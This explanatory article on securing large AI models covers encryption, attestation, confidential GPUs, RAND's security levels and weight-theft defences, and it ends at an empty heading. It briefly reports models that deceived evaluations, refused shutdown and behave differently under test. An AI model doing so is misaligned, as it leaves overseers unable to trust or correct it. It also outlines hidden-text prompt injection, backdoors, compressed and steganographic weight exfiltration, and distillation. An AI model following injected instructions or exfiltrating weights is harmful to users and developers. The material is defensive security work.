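# Encryption, authentication and control techniques for securing large AI models

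## What do encryption, authentication and control protect in a large model?

A large AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that uses them. Developers set the weights by training, which means repeatedly adjusting them until the model's outputs fit the training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or change it. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference.

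Engineers use three kinds of technique to secure a large model. Encryption turns data into a form that only the holder of a key can read. Authentication establishes who or what is at the other end of a connection, and whether a file came from its supposed source. Control techniques limit what a model does and what people can do with it, and range from training the model to refuse some requests to installing a switch that shuts it down. Encryption and authentication have decades of mathematics behind them, but the control of model behaviour is a much younger subject, which affects how far anyone should rely on it.

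### One patient record, from the hospital to the model and back

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise a patient's record and point out drug interactions. The model is too large for the hospital's own computers, so the developer that trained it runs it on a cloud host's machines.

The first risks arise before any patient is involved, because the developer has to put the weights on the host's machines. An intruder in the host's network, or an employee of the host or the developer, can copy them there. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it for another purpose. Tampering is harder to notice than theft. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, lists "backdoor injection" among the risks to a model's parameters. In this attack, somebody alters the model so that it behaves normally until a particular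 input triggers a planted response. A backdoor in the hospital's model might make it leave out interaction warnings whenever one manufacturer's drug appears in the record.

Someone who steals a doctor's password could log in as her and submit any record she has access to. An attacker could also impersonate the developer's service with a fake site that collects whatever the hospital uploads.

The record then crosses networks that belong to other companies, where their staff or an intruder could read an unprotected record or change a dose in it. Ordinary web encryption protects against both, but it ends at the host's machine. A conventional program needs plain numbers to calculate with, so the machine decrypts the record before inference, and the record and the weights are both readable in memory while it runs. The host's administrators can look at them, and the developer may keep a copy in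 its logs. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of what cryptography and AI can do for each other, note that a model's operator could quietly sell names and medical conditions to advertisers or insurers. They add that data can also be exposed without an attacker. Some ChatGPT users accidentally published their own sessions where search engines could index them, and a journalist identified one user who had wanted a résumé rewritten.

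When the summary comes back, the doctor has no way of seeing which program wrote it. The host or the developer could save money by running a smaller model, and an intruder could substitute a program of his own. Allen and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks what it means that their shadow is the wrong colour, and who receives an urgent diagnosis of "Umbrachromotosis" and a demand for a cryptocurrency deposit. What the user needs, in their notation, is assurance that

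Output = Program(Input),

so that the response is exactly what the named program computes from this prompt. Their fraudulent diagnosis is easy to spot. A summary from a cheaper model that misses one allergy is not. Privacy depends on the same equation, as they also note: if the program at the far end forwards prompts to an insurance company, a perfectly encrypted connection to it protects nobody.

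Harm is still possible when every machine and key is secure. The record may include an outside referral letter in which somebody has typed, in white letters on white paper, an instruction to recommend a particular clinic. In this attack, called prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, against its user's wishes. The doctor could also misuse the service by running a neighbour's record through it out of curiosity. And if the hospital lets the model place orders with the pharmacy, faulty output can result in a wrong prescription.

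No single tool can defend against all of these people at once, so security engineers begin by writing a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and which parties are trusted. A claim that a system is "secure" means little without one. The hospital might write, "The attacker is an administrator at the host who controls all the software on the machine but cannot open the chips; we trust the developer." The developer would write a different one, because a customer may be trying to extract the weights.

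### The cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption, the oldest of these tools, uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. If E is the encryption procedure, D the decryption procedure, k the key and m the message, then D(k, E(k, m)) = m, and without k the encrypted text should reveal nothing about m except its approximate length. The method is fast enough for very large files, such as a model with 70 billion weights, which fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Its weakness is that both sides need the same key, and a hospital that has never dealt with the developer has no safe way to receive one.

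Public-key encryption solves that problem with a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The RSA scheme does this with arithmetic on remainders. In a small example, the owner multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, publishes 33 and the number 3, and keeps the number 7 private. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The receiver computes 31⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves the original 4. The private 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). So anyone who can factor 33 can work out the private key. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a way to factor their product in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. A large enough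 quantum computer could do it, which is why standards bodies are replacing RSA. Public-key arithmetic is slow, so a browser uses it only at the start of a connection, to agree on a fresh symmetric key with the server.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input into 256 bits, whether it is a single word or 140 gigabytes of weights. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint completely, and no one knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint. On its own, a hash protects better against accidental changes than deliberate tampering, because an intruder who can replace the weights on a server can often replace the published hash too.

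A digital signature reverses the roles of the two keys. The developer computes the hash of the weights and transforms it with the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public key. For example, if the hash is 5, the signature is the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 33, which is 14. A checker divides 14³ by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. The host can therefore confirm that the file on its disks is the one the developer released. It can't tell from the signature whether the model is any good, because the signature would be just as valid if the developer had trained the model on poisoned data.

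The hospital's browser also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems already trust. The browser checks the certificate to rule out the fake site, which works as long as the authority did its job. Allen and colleagues use "certificate" for something more ambitious, a statement from a trusted computer that a particular program produced a particular output.

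### Three kinds of assurance

How much the hospital should believe any of this depends on the reason behind it.

The security of a well-designed cipher or signature scheme rests on a hard mathematical problem, and cryptographers can state it exactly. Any attacker whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length has only a negligible probability of success, meaning that as keys get longer, the probability eventually falls below one divided by any given polynomial in the key length. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key. The claim also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided the underlying problem is as hard as people believe, but it does not cover theft of the key, such as someone copying it from an unlocked computer.

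Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. The processor can also sign a report of what software it has loaded, which is called attestation. The cryptography involved is only as trustworthy as the chip. According to Allen and colleagues, a TEE's user has to trust the manufacturer, trust that secrets do not leak through side channels such as timing, and rely on someone to keep physical attackers away from the machine. They add that nothing in the technical design prevents a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake environment. A zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else, relies only on mathematical hardness. However, it takes several orders of magnitude more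 computation, so people accept having to trust the hardware.

Neither mathematical proof nor hardware can usually guarantee how a model will behave, so developers rely on tests. Suppose a developer plants hidden instructions in 3,000 referral letters and the model ignores them all. If the true failure rate is p, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. The developer can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand such letters would succeed.

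That result is respectable, but it is a different kind of claim from the cryptographic "secure with probability 99.9%", because it holds only for letters drawn in the same way as the test letters. An attacker looks for letters that work. Even an unskilled attacker who submits a thousand independent variants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Testing every input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs that are only 100 pieces long. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the defender, whereas a tester who wants to halve the bound of 3/n has to run twice as many tests.

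Confidence in cryptography also rests on failed attacks, so it is not certain either. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard; people believe it because many able mathematicians have tried to find an easy method and failed. But they were all attacking one precisely stated problem, which stays the same when the hospital changes its software. With a model, people do not even agree on what counts as a failure (for example, whether an over-cautious summary is one), and each new version needs new tests. Sheehan and Singer, whose account of Chinese policy comes up below, describe the measurement science behind AI safety evaluations as still relatively immature, in China and elsewhere. A model may also behave differently when it is under test. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, the newest edition of the Chinese framework addresses actual cases of models that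 deceived evaluations and refused shutdown commands.

Tests are still necessary, because a proof that Output = Program(Input) does not show whether Program gives sound medical advice, and only tests can provide evidence about that. Allen and colleagues argue that defences inside the model will be inadequate as AI agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that systems also need protection around the model. That seems right, at least for failures that someone can specify in advance, such as a prescription issued without a doctor's approval.

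### What "controllable" means in policy texts

Governments talk about control more loosely than engineers do. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a good example because so much Chinese standards work follows from it. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China published it in September 2025: TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, and the national computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stress that the framework is not binding, but expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

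An official at the response centre described the aim as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The Chinese word for "safe" here, 安全, covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, as the translator explains in a note to CAC and NDRC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), a set of rules for government offices.

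"Controllable" has at least two meanings, one of which concerns what the model does. An appendix to Framework 2.0 calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity professor whom Jiang (2025) quotes in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reads the new principle on loss of control in this sense, as a guard against runaway systems that could threaten human survival.

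The other meaning of control concerns who commands the technology. The 2024 edition of TC260's framework lists, among the risks inherent in AI systems, that certain countries might use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. OhmyNews reports that the 2026 edition includes the same risk and lists respect for national sovereignty among its criteria for trustworthy AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the 2025 edition as keeping the structure of the first and adding detail, so it very probably includes the risk too. Sheehan and Singer interpret escape from human control as also meaning escape from the party's control.

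A hospital can have control in one sense without having it in the other. If the hospital were in China and rented an American model, a doctor might approve every output and an administrator might have a reliable off switch, but the developer could still withdraw the service at short notice. Using a domestic model on domestic chips would remove that dependence, but the model might still follow the instructions in white text in the referral letter.

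Geopolitechs lists technical measures: explainability, adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them), watermarks in generated content, and kill switches. Developers should be able to roll back to an earlier version, and those who deploy a model should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities and keep logs once it is running. The drafters also want developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training set. Few of these measures offer anything like a cryptographic guarantee. For instance, a developer can find out whether adversarial training has worked only by testing. The 2024 edition included one plainly cryptographic idea, digital certificates to label AI systems that serve the public.

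TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced Framework 2.0 on 14 September 2026. It keeps "safe and controllable" (安全可控) among its guiding principles and adds an appendix on AI agents. According to OhmyNews, the appendix calls for a unique identity for each agent, only the permissions its task requires, human approval of high-risk operations, and the withdrawal of its credentials when it goes out of service.

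## Does encrypting stored weights stop them from being stolen?

Encrypting stored weights protects them from a thief who gets the file but not the key, for example by stealing a disk or tapping a cable between two data centres. Few serious thieves would use these methods. An intruder can instead copy the weights from a server, which has to decrypt them before it can run the model, or steal the credentials that unlock the key.

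### Keys that encrypt other keys

Developers can protect stored weights with envelope encryption, which uses two keys. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the developer encrypts the one-terabyte file W with a random data key k, producing E(k, W). The developer then encrypts k with a master key m and stores the result, E(m, k), beside E(k, W). Someone who copies the whole disk gets both but can read neither without m.

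The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally and never exports it. To load the model, a server sends E(m, k) to a key management system and proves its identity. The system checks the request against the developer's access rules, which might admit only the inference servers at one site or require approval from two engineers. If the request passes, the HSM decrypts k and the system sends it to the server over an encrypted connection. A stricter rule allows k to be sent only to a machine whose attestation report shows that it is running approved software.

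With two keys, a developer can replace the master key m every year by re-encrypting the 32 bytes of k instead of a terabyte of weights. Each release of k also leaves a log entry. The developer can stop releasing k to a server by changing a rule, but a server that already has k keeps it. Encryption takes little computing time, since ordinary processors have built-in instructions for the standard cipher and can decrypt gigabytes per second. The bigger drawback is that losing every copy of m would make the weights unreadable to their owner too.

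### What a thief attacks instead

A thief can steal encrypted weights without guessing the key. An intruder who controls the server's operating system can copy the decrypted weights from memory, often along with the data key. An intruder with the server's credentials can also request k from the key management system, and the request will look routine in the log.

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts for a report on weight theft and listed 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights. Only four attack the access-control system itself, for instance through a flaw in its encryption. Many of the others are mundane. For example, the breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

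Extra copies of the weights are another weakness. RAND notes that popular software for retraining models and studying their inner workings gives researchers full access to the weights. If someone forgets an unencrypted copy on a research server, a thief can take it without needing the key in the hardware security module.

An insider may already have permission to use the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit one without revealing itself. It can approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and propose a scheme that supposedly slows it down.

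RAND therefore recommends that staff use software that runs the model for them but never gives them the weights. Such software is easy to get wrong. For example, if a function returns any single weight by its number, someone could copy a trillion-weight model by calling it a trillion times. RAND also recommends letting no more than 20 people copy the weights. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless only a few tens of people had any access to them, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

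### RAND's five levels, and where developers stand

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. For each class, it defines a security level (SL), which is the protection needed to stop those attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | 128-bit encryption, access logs |
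| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | 256-bit encryption, a key management system, weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, insiders | Copy-resistant software, few storage sites, two-person approval of sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on all outgoing traffic, trusted execution environments when available |
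| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, no back-up route for recovering keys |

Stored weights have ordinary encryption by SL2, a level that does not cover attacks by insiders. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks rather than a standard, and its experts mostly agreed on the first two. Opinions on the top two ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

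In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a security standard called ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on which programs company computers may run, and preliminary limits on outgoing traffic. In the accompanying report, Anthropic says it designed the weight protections against non-state attackers. The company's policy, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but excluded insiders working for a state. That is close to RAND's SL3. The post argues that Anthropic probably does not meet even this standard, but outsiders cannot confirm this without inspecting the controls.

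Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the standard, works with security engineers from frontier developers, and its *About* page gives 2028 or 2029 as the target for reaching SL5. The people drafting the standard evidently do not think the industry can stop a determined leading state in 2026.

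### How long it takes to send a trillion weights

The size of the weights helps the defender. Lowering the transfer rate from 1 gigabit to 1 megabit a second increases the time needed to send one terabyte from about 2.2 hours to about 93 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A limit on the total amount of data leaving the data centre is stronger, because it does not depend on anyone noticing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody has stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

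At SL4, RAND suggests limiting all data leaving the protected site each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, and enforcing the limit in hardware, for instance with low-bandwidth cables. For the one-terabyte model, that means 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that ten pages of text come to 240,000 bits, so the site could serve about 4,600 people reading ten pages a day each. This small capacity helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Compressing the answers would help, since text compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a layered design in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model outside the boundary, which writes the full reply.

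Thieves can also compress the weights. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with references to a shared set of typical values, then retrained the reconstructed model to repair the damage. A thief can repair the model once, whereas a company serving customers needs a compressed model that runs efficiently as it is. The table shows the trillion-weight model at different degrees of compression.

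| Bits per weight | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Time at 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days | 2.9 years |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 3 months |

The evidence gets weaker at lower bit counts. RAND considers 4-bit copies good enough to plan for. At 1.15 bits, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 56.5% before compression. A model with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. The 0.1-bit figure comes from comparing the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model with the originals, without a full test of what the model could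 still do. RAND advises assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look, which seems a sensible margin.

An attacker can defeat any per-machine limit by splitting the transfer across many machines. Ten thousand servers each sending 1 megabit a second would together move the uncompressed terabyte in about 13 minutes. Staff quotas add up in the same way. One of RAND's examples for SL3 gives up to 50 accounts a gigabyte a month each, or 600 gigabytes a year if one intruder controls them all.

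The SL5 Task Force would keep weights in enclaves with no network links between them. Its *SC 7.21* would require larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. *SC 7.10* adds the condition that the weights must be substantially larger than the outputs people need. The task force's *Open Questions* still lists the right limit as unresolved.

A patient thief can also hide the weights inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues model, the intruder already controls the server and sends the answers to fake customer accounts. The theft takes

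T = (M × c) / (E × N × s) days,

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of 10%. With text alone, the uncompressed theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts this to 188 days. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing rises from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one picture a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days.

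These numbers are rough. Compression to 1/32 of the original size leaves half a bit per weight, and at a similar level the 1.5-billion-weight model lost eight points on MMLU. The formula also uses a fixed daily chance of detection, however active the thief is.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce the share of a model's output that can hide stolen data. A language model picks each word-piece using random numbers generated from a known starting value, the seed. A separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same seed and check whether the model would have picked that word-piece. Small rounding differences between machines cause some mismatches even without tampering, and a thief can hide data only among those. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the usable share to below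 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of about one, though a thief who compressed the file tenfold would need only 20.

Developers could also keep changing the weights. In the attention layers of a language model, two weight matrices, Q and K, affect the output only through the product QᵀK. A server can replace K with OK and Q with O⁻ᵀQ, where O is any invertible matrix, because

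(O⁻ᵀQ)ᵀ(OK) = QᵀO⁻¹OK = QᵀK.

If the server picks a new O at regular intervals, pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. But the product stays the same, and Brown and colleagues showed that a thief can use it to convert the pieces back to a common form. They made one layer useful again after a few tens of training steps, though restoring a whole model was much harder. Training a model to resist compression helped by only 3 to 10%.

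### Copying a model by asking it questions

A customer can try to copy a model without breaking into anything, by working out its weights from its answers. This is called model extraction. The simplest target is a classifier that turns 20 inputs, x, into a probability p by the rule log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. Each answer gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns, so an attacker can solve for all of them with 21 well-chosen questions. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack by Tramèr and co-workers that extracted a classifier of this type through its public interface.

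Nobody can solve for a whole large language model this way, but its final layer is more exposed. This layer might multiply 8,000 internal numbers by a matrix to produce scores for 100,000 word-pieces. The matrix would then have 800 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model's total. However many prompts the attacker sends, the lists of scores all lie in the same 8,000-dimensional space. With enough lists, the attacker can use linear algebra to recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and co-workers stole the final layer of a model in 2024, as Brown and colleagues recount. RAND suggests adding a little noise to the scores to make such calculations harder.

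Distillation is the more practical threat. The attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them, without learning the original weights. A billion word-pieces of answers take up about 4.5 gigabytes as plain text, less than half a percent of the size of the one-terabyte model, so a traffic limit based on the size of the weights offers little protection. Generating those answers would cost less than $5,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of the cost of running a frontier model, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

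Brown and colleagues say that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them weak evidence about 2026 models. Their own experiment gives some idea of how much real weights contribute to performance. When they gave randomly chosen weights the same retraining as the compressed 1.5-billion-weight model, the result scored 25.6% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve. This did not test distillation, however, because the training text did not come from the target model's answers, and a distiller would normally start from a model that already works.

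Encryption cannot prevent distillation, in which a customer trains an imitation on the model's answers, because the customer has to be able to read those answers. A fingerprint may later help the developer show where an imitation came from. To prevent distillation, RAND suggests limiting how fast each account can query the model and blocking queries that look like distillation. Since a distiller can spread the work over many accounts, the developer has to look for patterns across all users. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knows how well such AI-specific defences work. A separate RAND list of controls includes replacing the deployed model with a less capable one, so that there is less to copy.

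## How can a model stay encrypted while it runs?

With today's chips, a model can stay encrypted almost everywhere except inside the processors that run it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights and records inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). An intruder who takes over the rest of the server should find only encrypted data or be denied access.

### A confidential launch, step by step

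Suppose the developer wants to run its model for the hospital on a host's machine. The developer wants to protect its weights, the hospital wants to protect its records, and the host wants to keep the developer's program from attacking its other customers. NVIDIA, the chip maker, calls this a three-way trust dilemma in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. The launch below follows NVIDIA's guide, *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

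The developer first packs its software into an image, a file containing everything the machine will load, and signs the image. The developer also encrypts the weights with a data key k, as it does for storage, and writes a release policy listing the software, hardware and settings it will accept.

The host then starts a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. The program that manages it, the hypervisor, can normally read all its memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that prevent this by encrypting the memory with keys the hypervisor never receives.

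While the virtual machine loads, the hardware and the start-up software measure it, which means that they hash what goes in. They can do this piece by piece. If xᵢ is the next piece and H the hash function, the running measurement is

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ).

The final value m depends on every piece and on their order, so altering one line of code changes it. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a model's arithmetic, runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU's driver inside the virtual machine sets up a session key with the GPU so that the two can exchange encrypted data.

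Next, the virtual machine generates a key pair and asks for k. The request goes to a key broker, a server that releases keys only to machines that satisfy the policy. The broker replies with a nonce n, a random number for one use. The CPU then signs a report,

R = Sign(c; m, H(n, p)),

where c is the CPU's private signing key and p is the virtual machine's new public key. The GPU signs a report of its own, with a key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture.

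The broker checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with the policy. It rejects a replayed report because n is wrong, a public key swapped in by the host because the signature is invalid, and altered software because m is wrong. If everything matches, the broker encrypts k so that only this virtual machine can read it. The machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

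The hospital's computer makes the same kind of check before sending the record, which it encrypts with a public key that the report covers. Unlike data sent over an ordinary web connection, the record stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE.

| Party | What it learns | What should stay hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That approved software on approved hardware asked for the key | The record and the summary, unless its own software sends them out |
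| Host | The size and timing of messages, and which model is running | The weights, the key, the record and the summary |
| Hospital | The summary, and which hardware and software produced it | The weights and their key |
| Key broker | The weight key, and the evidence from the machine | The record and the summary |

The exception in the developer's row matters a great deal to the hospital, because an approved program passes attestation even if it copies records into a log. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists malicious images, logging by the application and a corrupt administrator of the key broker as threats the design does not protect against. The hospital therefore needs either someone to inspect the program's source code or a rule that blocks the program's outgoing connections. The host can still switch the machine off.

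A launch measurement m can also become outdated, because it stays the same even if someone exploits a bug in the program an hour after launch. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) therefore separates evidence about the platform and the software image from evidence about what the software is doing while it runs.

### What the GPU encrypts

A large model rarely fits on one GPU, so its data moves between several chips. NVIDIA's H100 (Hopper generation) and its successor, the B200 (Blackwell generation), protect different parts of that route.

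| Where the data is | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Link between CPU and GPU (PCIe) | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| The GPU's own memory (HBM) | Not encrypted | Sources differ |

The entries for the links come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). On the link to the CPU, both chips normally use a "bounce buffer", an area of unprotected memory through which only encrypted data passes. The sender encrypts a block and leaves it there, and the receiver copies it into protected memory, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it. Blackwell chips can also encrypt data directly on the link, without the buffer, but only with a compatible CPU and drivers.

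The H100 blocks outside access to the GPU's own memory but leaves the contents unencrypted. It is less clear whether the Blackwell generation encrypts them. ETH Zurich researchers, whose study is discussed below, write that it does, but they had no Blackwell chip to test. NVIDIA's white paper describes encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs but doesn't state that their memory is encrypted. A buyer concerned about hardware tampering should ask NVIDIA for a written answer.

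Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges both gaps in a service that runs on H100s. Meta argues that the chip's packaging and the memory's speed make interception difficult, and that nobody sells equipment for tapping NVLink. The lack of equipment for sale offers little protection against a state, which could build its own.

According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and the links between them.

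### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market that benefits from reporting a small slowdown, but their method is careful. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, which had eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors, and changed only whether confidential mode was on.

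| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference, 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Inference, the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| Inference on one GPU, modified serving software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |

Encrypting data accounts for little of the variation in the inference figures. A GPU runs many small programs called kernels, and the CPU has to submit each one. In confidential mode, the CPU sends them over an encrypted control channel, and Asad and Grunseid found that each submission took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45.

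They then built an artificial version of the decoding step, in which a language model produces its next word-piece. The CPU had to submit work to the GPU about 181 times during the step, which took 2,644 microseconds without confidential mode and 6,358 with it, a slowdown of 2.41 times. Next they recorded the whole step as a single package, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, so that the CPU submitted only once. The step now took 2,500 microseconds without confidential mode and 2,589 with it, a slowdown of 1.04 times. The GPU did the same arithmetic in both versions, so confidential mode can't be slowing down the arithmetic.

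Asad and Grunseid propose a rule based on this, that the delay equals the number of submissions times about 12 microseconds. The rule is rougher than they suggest. For the artificial step, it predicts about 2,200 microseconds, but the measured delay was about 3,700, so about 40% of the delay must have another cause.

The loss of 34 to 39% was measured on an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models. After each step, the GPU sends the chosen word-piece back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode it had to wait for the copy to finish. Under the heaviest load tested, the GPU was busy only 57% of the time, down from 74%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, and the loss fell to under 1%. That figure comes from a model nine times as large as the one in the unmodified test, and a fixed delay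 slows a large model proportionally less. But they also report that the change cut the time per word-piece on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

Encrypting the links between GPUs lowered their bandwidth by 10 to 18%, a loss that better software cannot remove. GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so the slowdown is greatest when answers are short. With 1,024-token prompts, the throughput of the 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs fell by 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. These throughput figures come from single runs and could be off by about two percentage points.

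The hospital's overhead is near the high end because its records are long and its summaries are short. For such workloads, the overhead depends heavily on how engineers divide the model among the GPUs. With inputs of 32,000 word-pieces and answers of 256, a model with its attention layers split across GPUs lost 14.5%, while a different model in which each GPU handled attention by itself lost 1.9%. Training has a higher overhead because the GPUs must constantly exchange data. In one test with 8-bit numbers, confidential mode made each training step 24% longer.

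Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A much larger model would need several machines, and the slowdown could then be far greater because confidential mode blocks the fast path that lets a GPU exchange data directly with a network card. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect. They also left out start-up time and attestation, and did not test whether the protection works.

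*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent check from researchers at ETH Zurich, although Intel supplied hardware and support. On one rented H100 running a 7-billion-weight model, confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, with smaller losses as prompts grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. The comparison was less controlled because the confidential and ordinary runs used different types of rented machine. The researchers also cite earlier work in which confidential H100 servers exchanged data at 3 gigabytes a second instead of 40.

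Confidential CPUs can also be useful for small workloads, where a rented GPU was up to twice as expensive per token. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on an Intel processor reduced throughput by roughly 5 to 11% when the model fitted on a single processor. The CPU's price advantage disappeared with longer prompts or more simultaneous requests, so this will not help a hospital that needs a frontier model.

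The two studies are hard to reconcile. Chrapek and colleagues used the serving program vLLM. When Asad and Grunseid ran a newer version of it on a B200 with a 9-billion-weight model, confidential mode reduced throughput by a third. The chips and models differed, and neither study isolates the cause. NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5% in its own benchmark, which used the newer B300 and modified SGLang software. A loss of less than 10% therefore looks realistic for long-answer workloads on software tuned for confidential mode, but an operator who switches the mode on without tuning the software could lose a third.

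### What customers and outsiders can check

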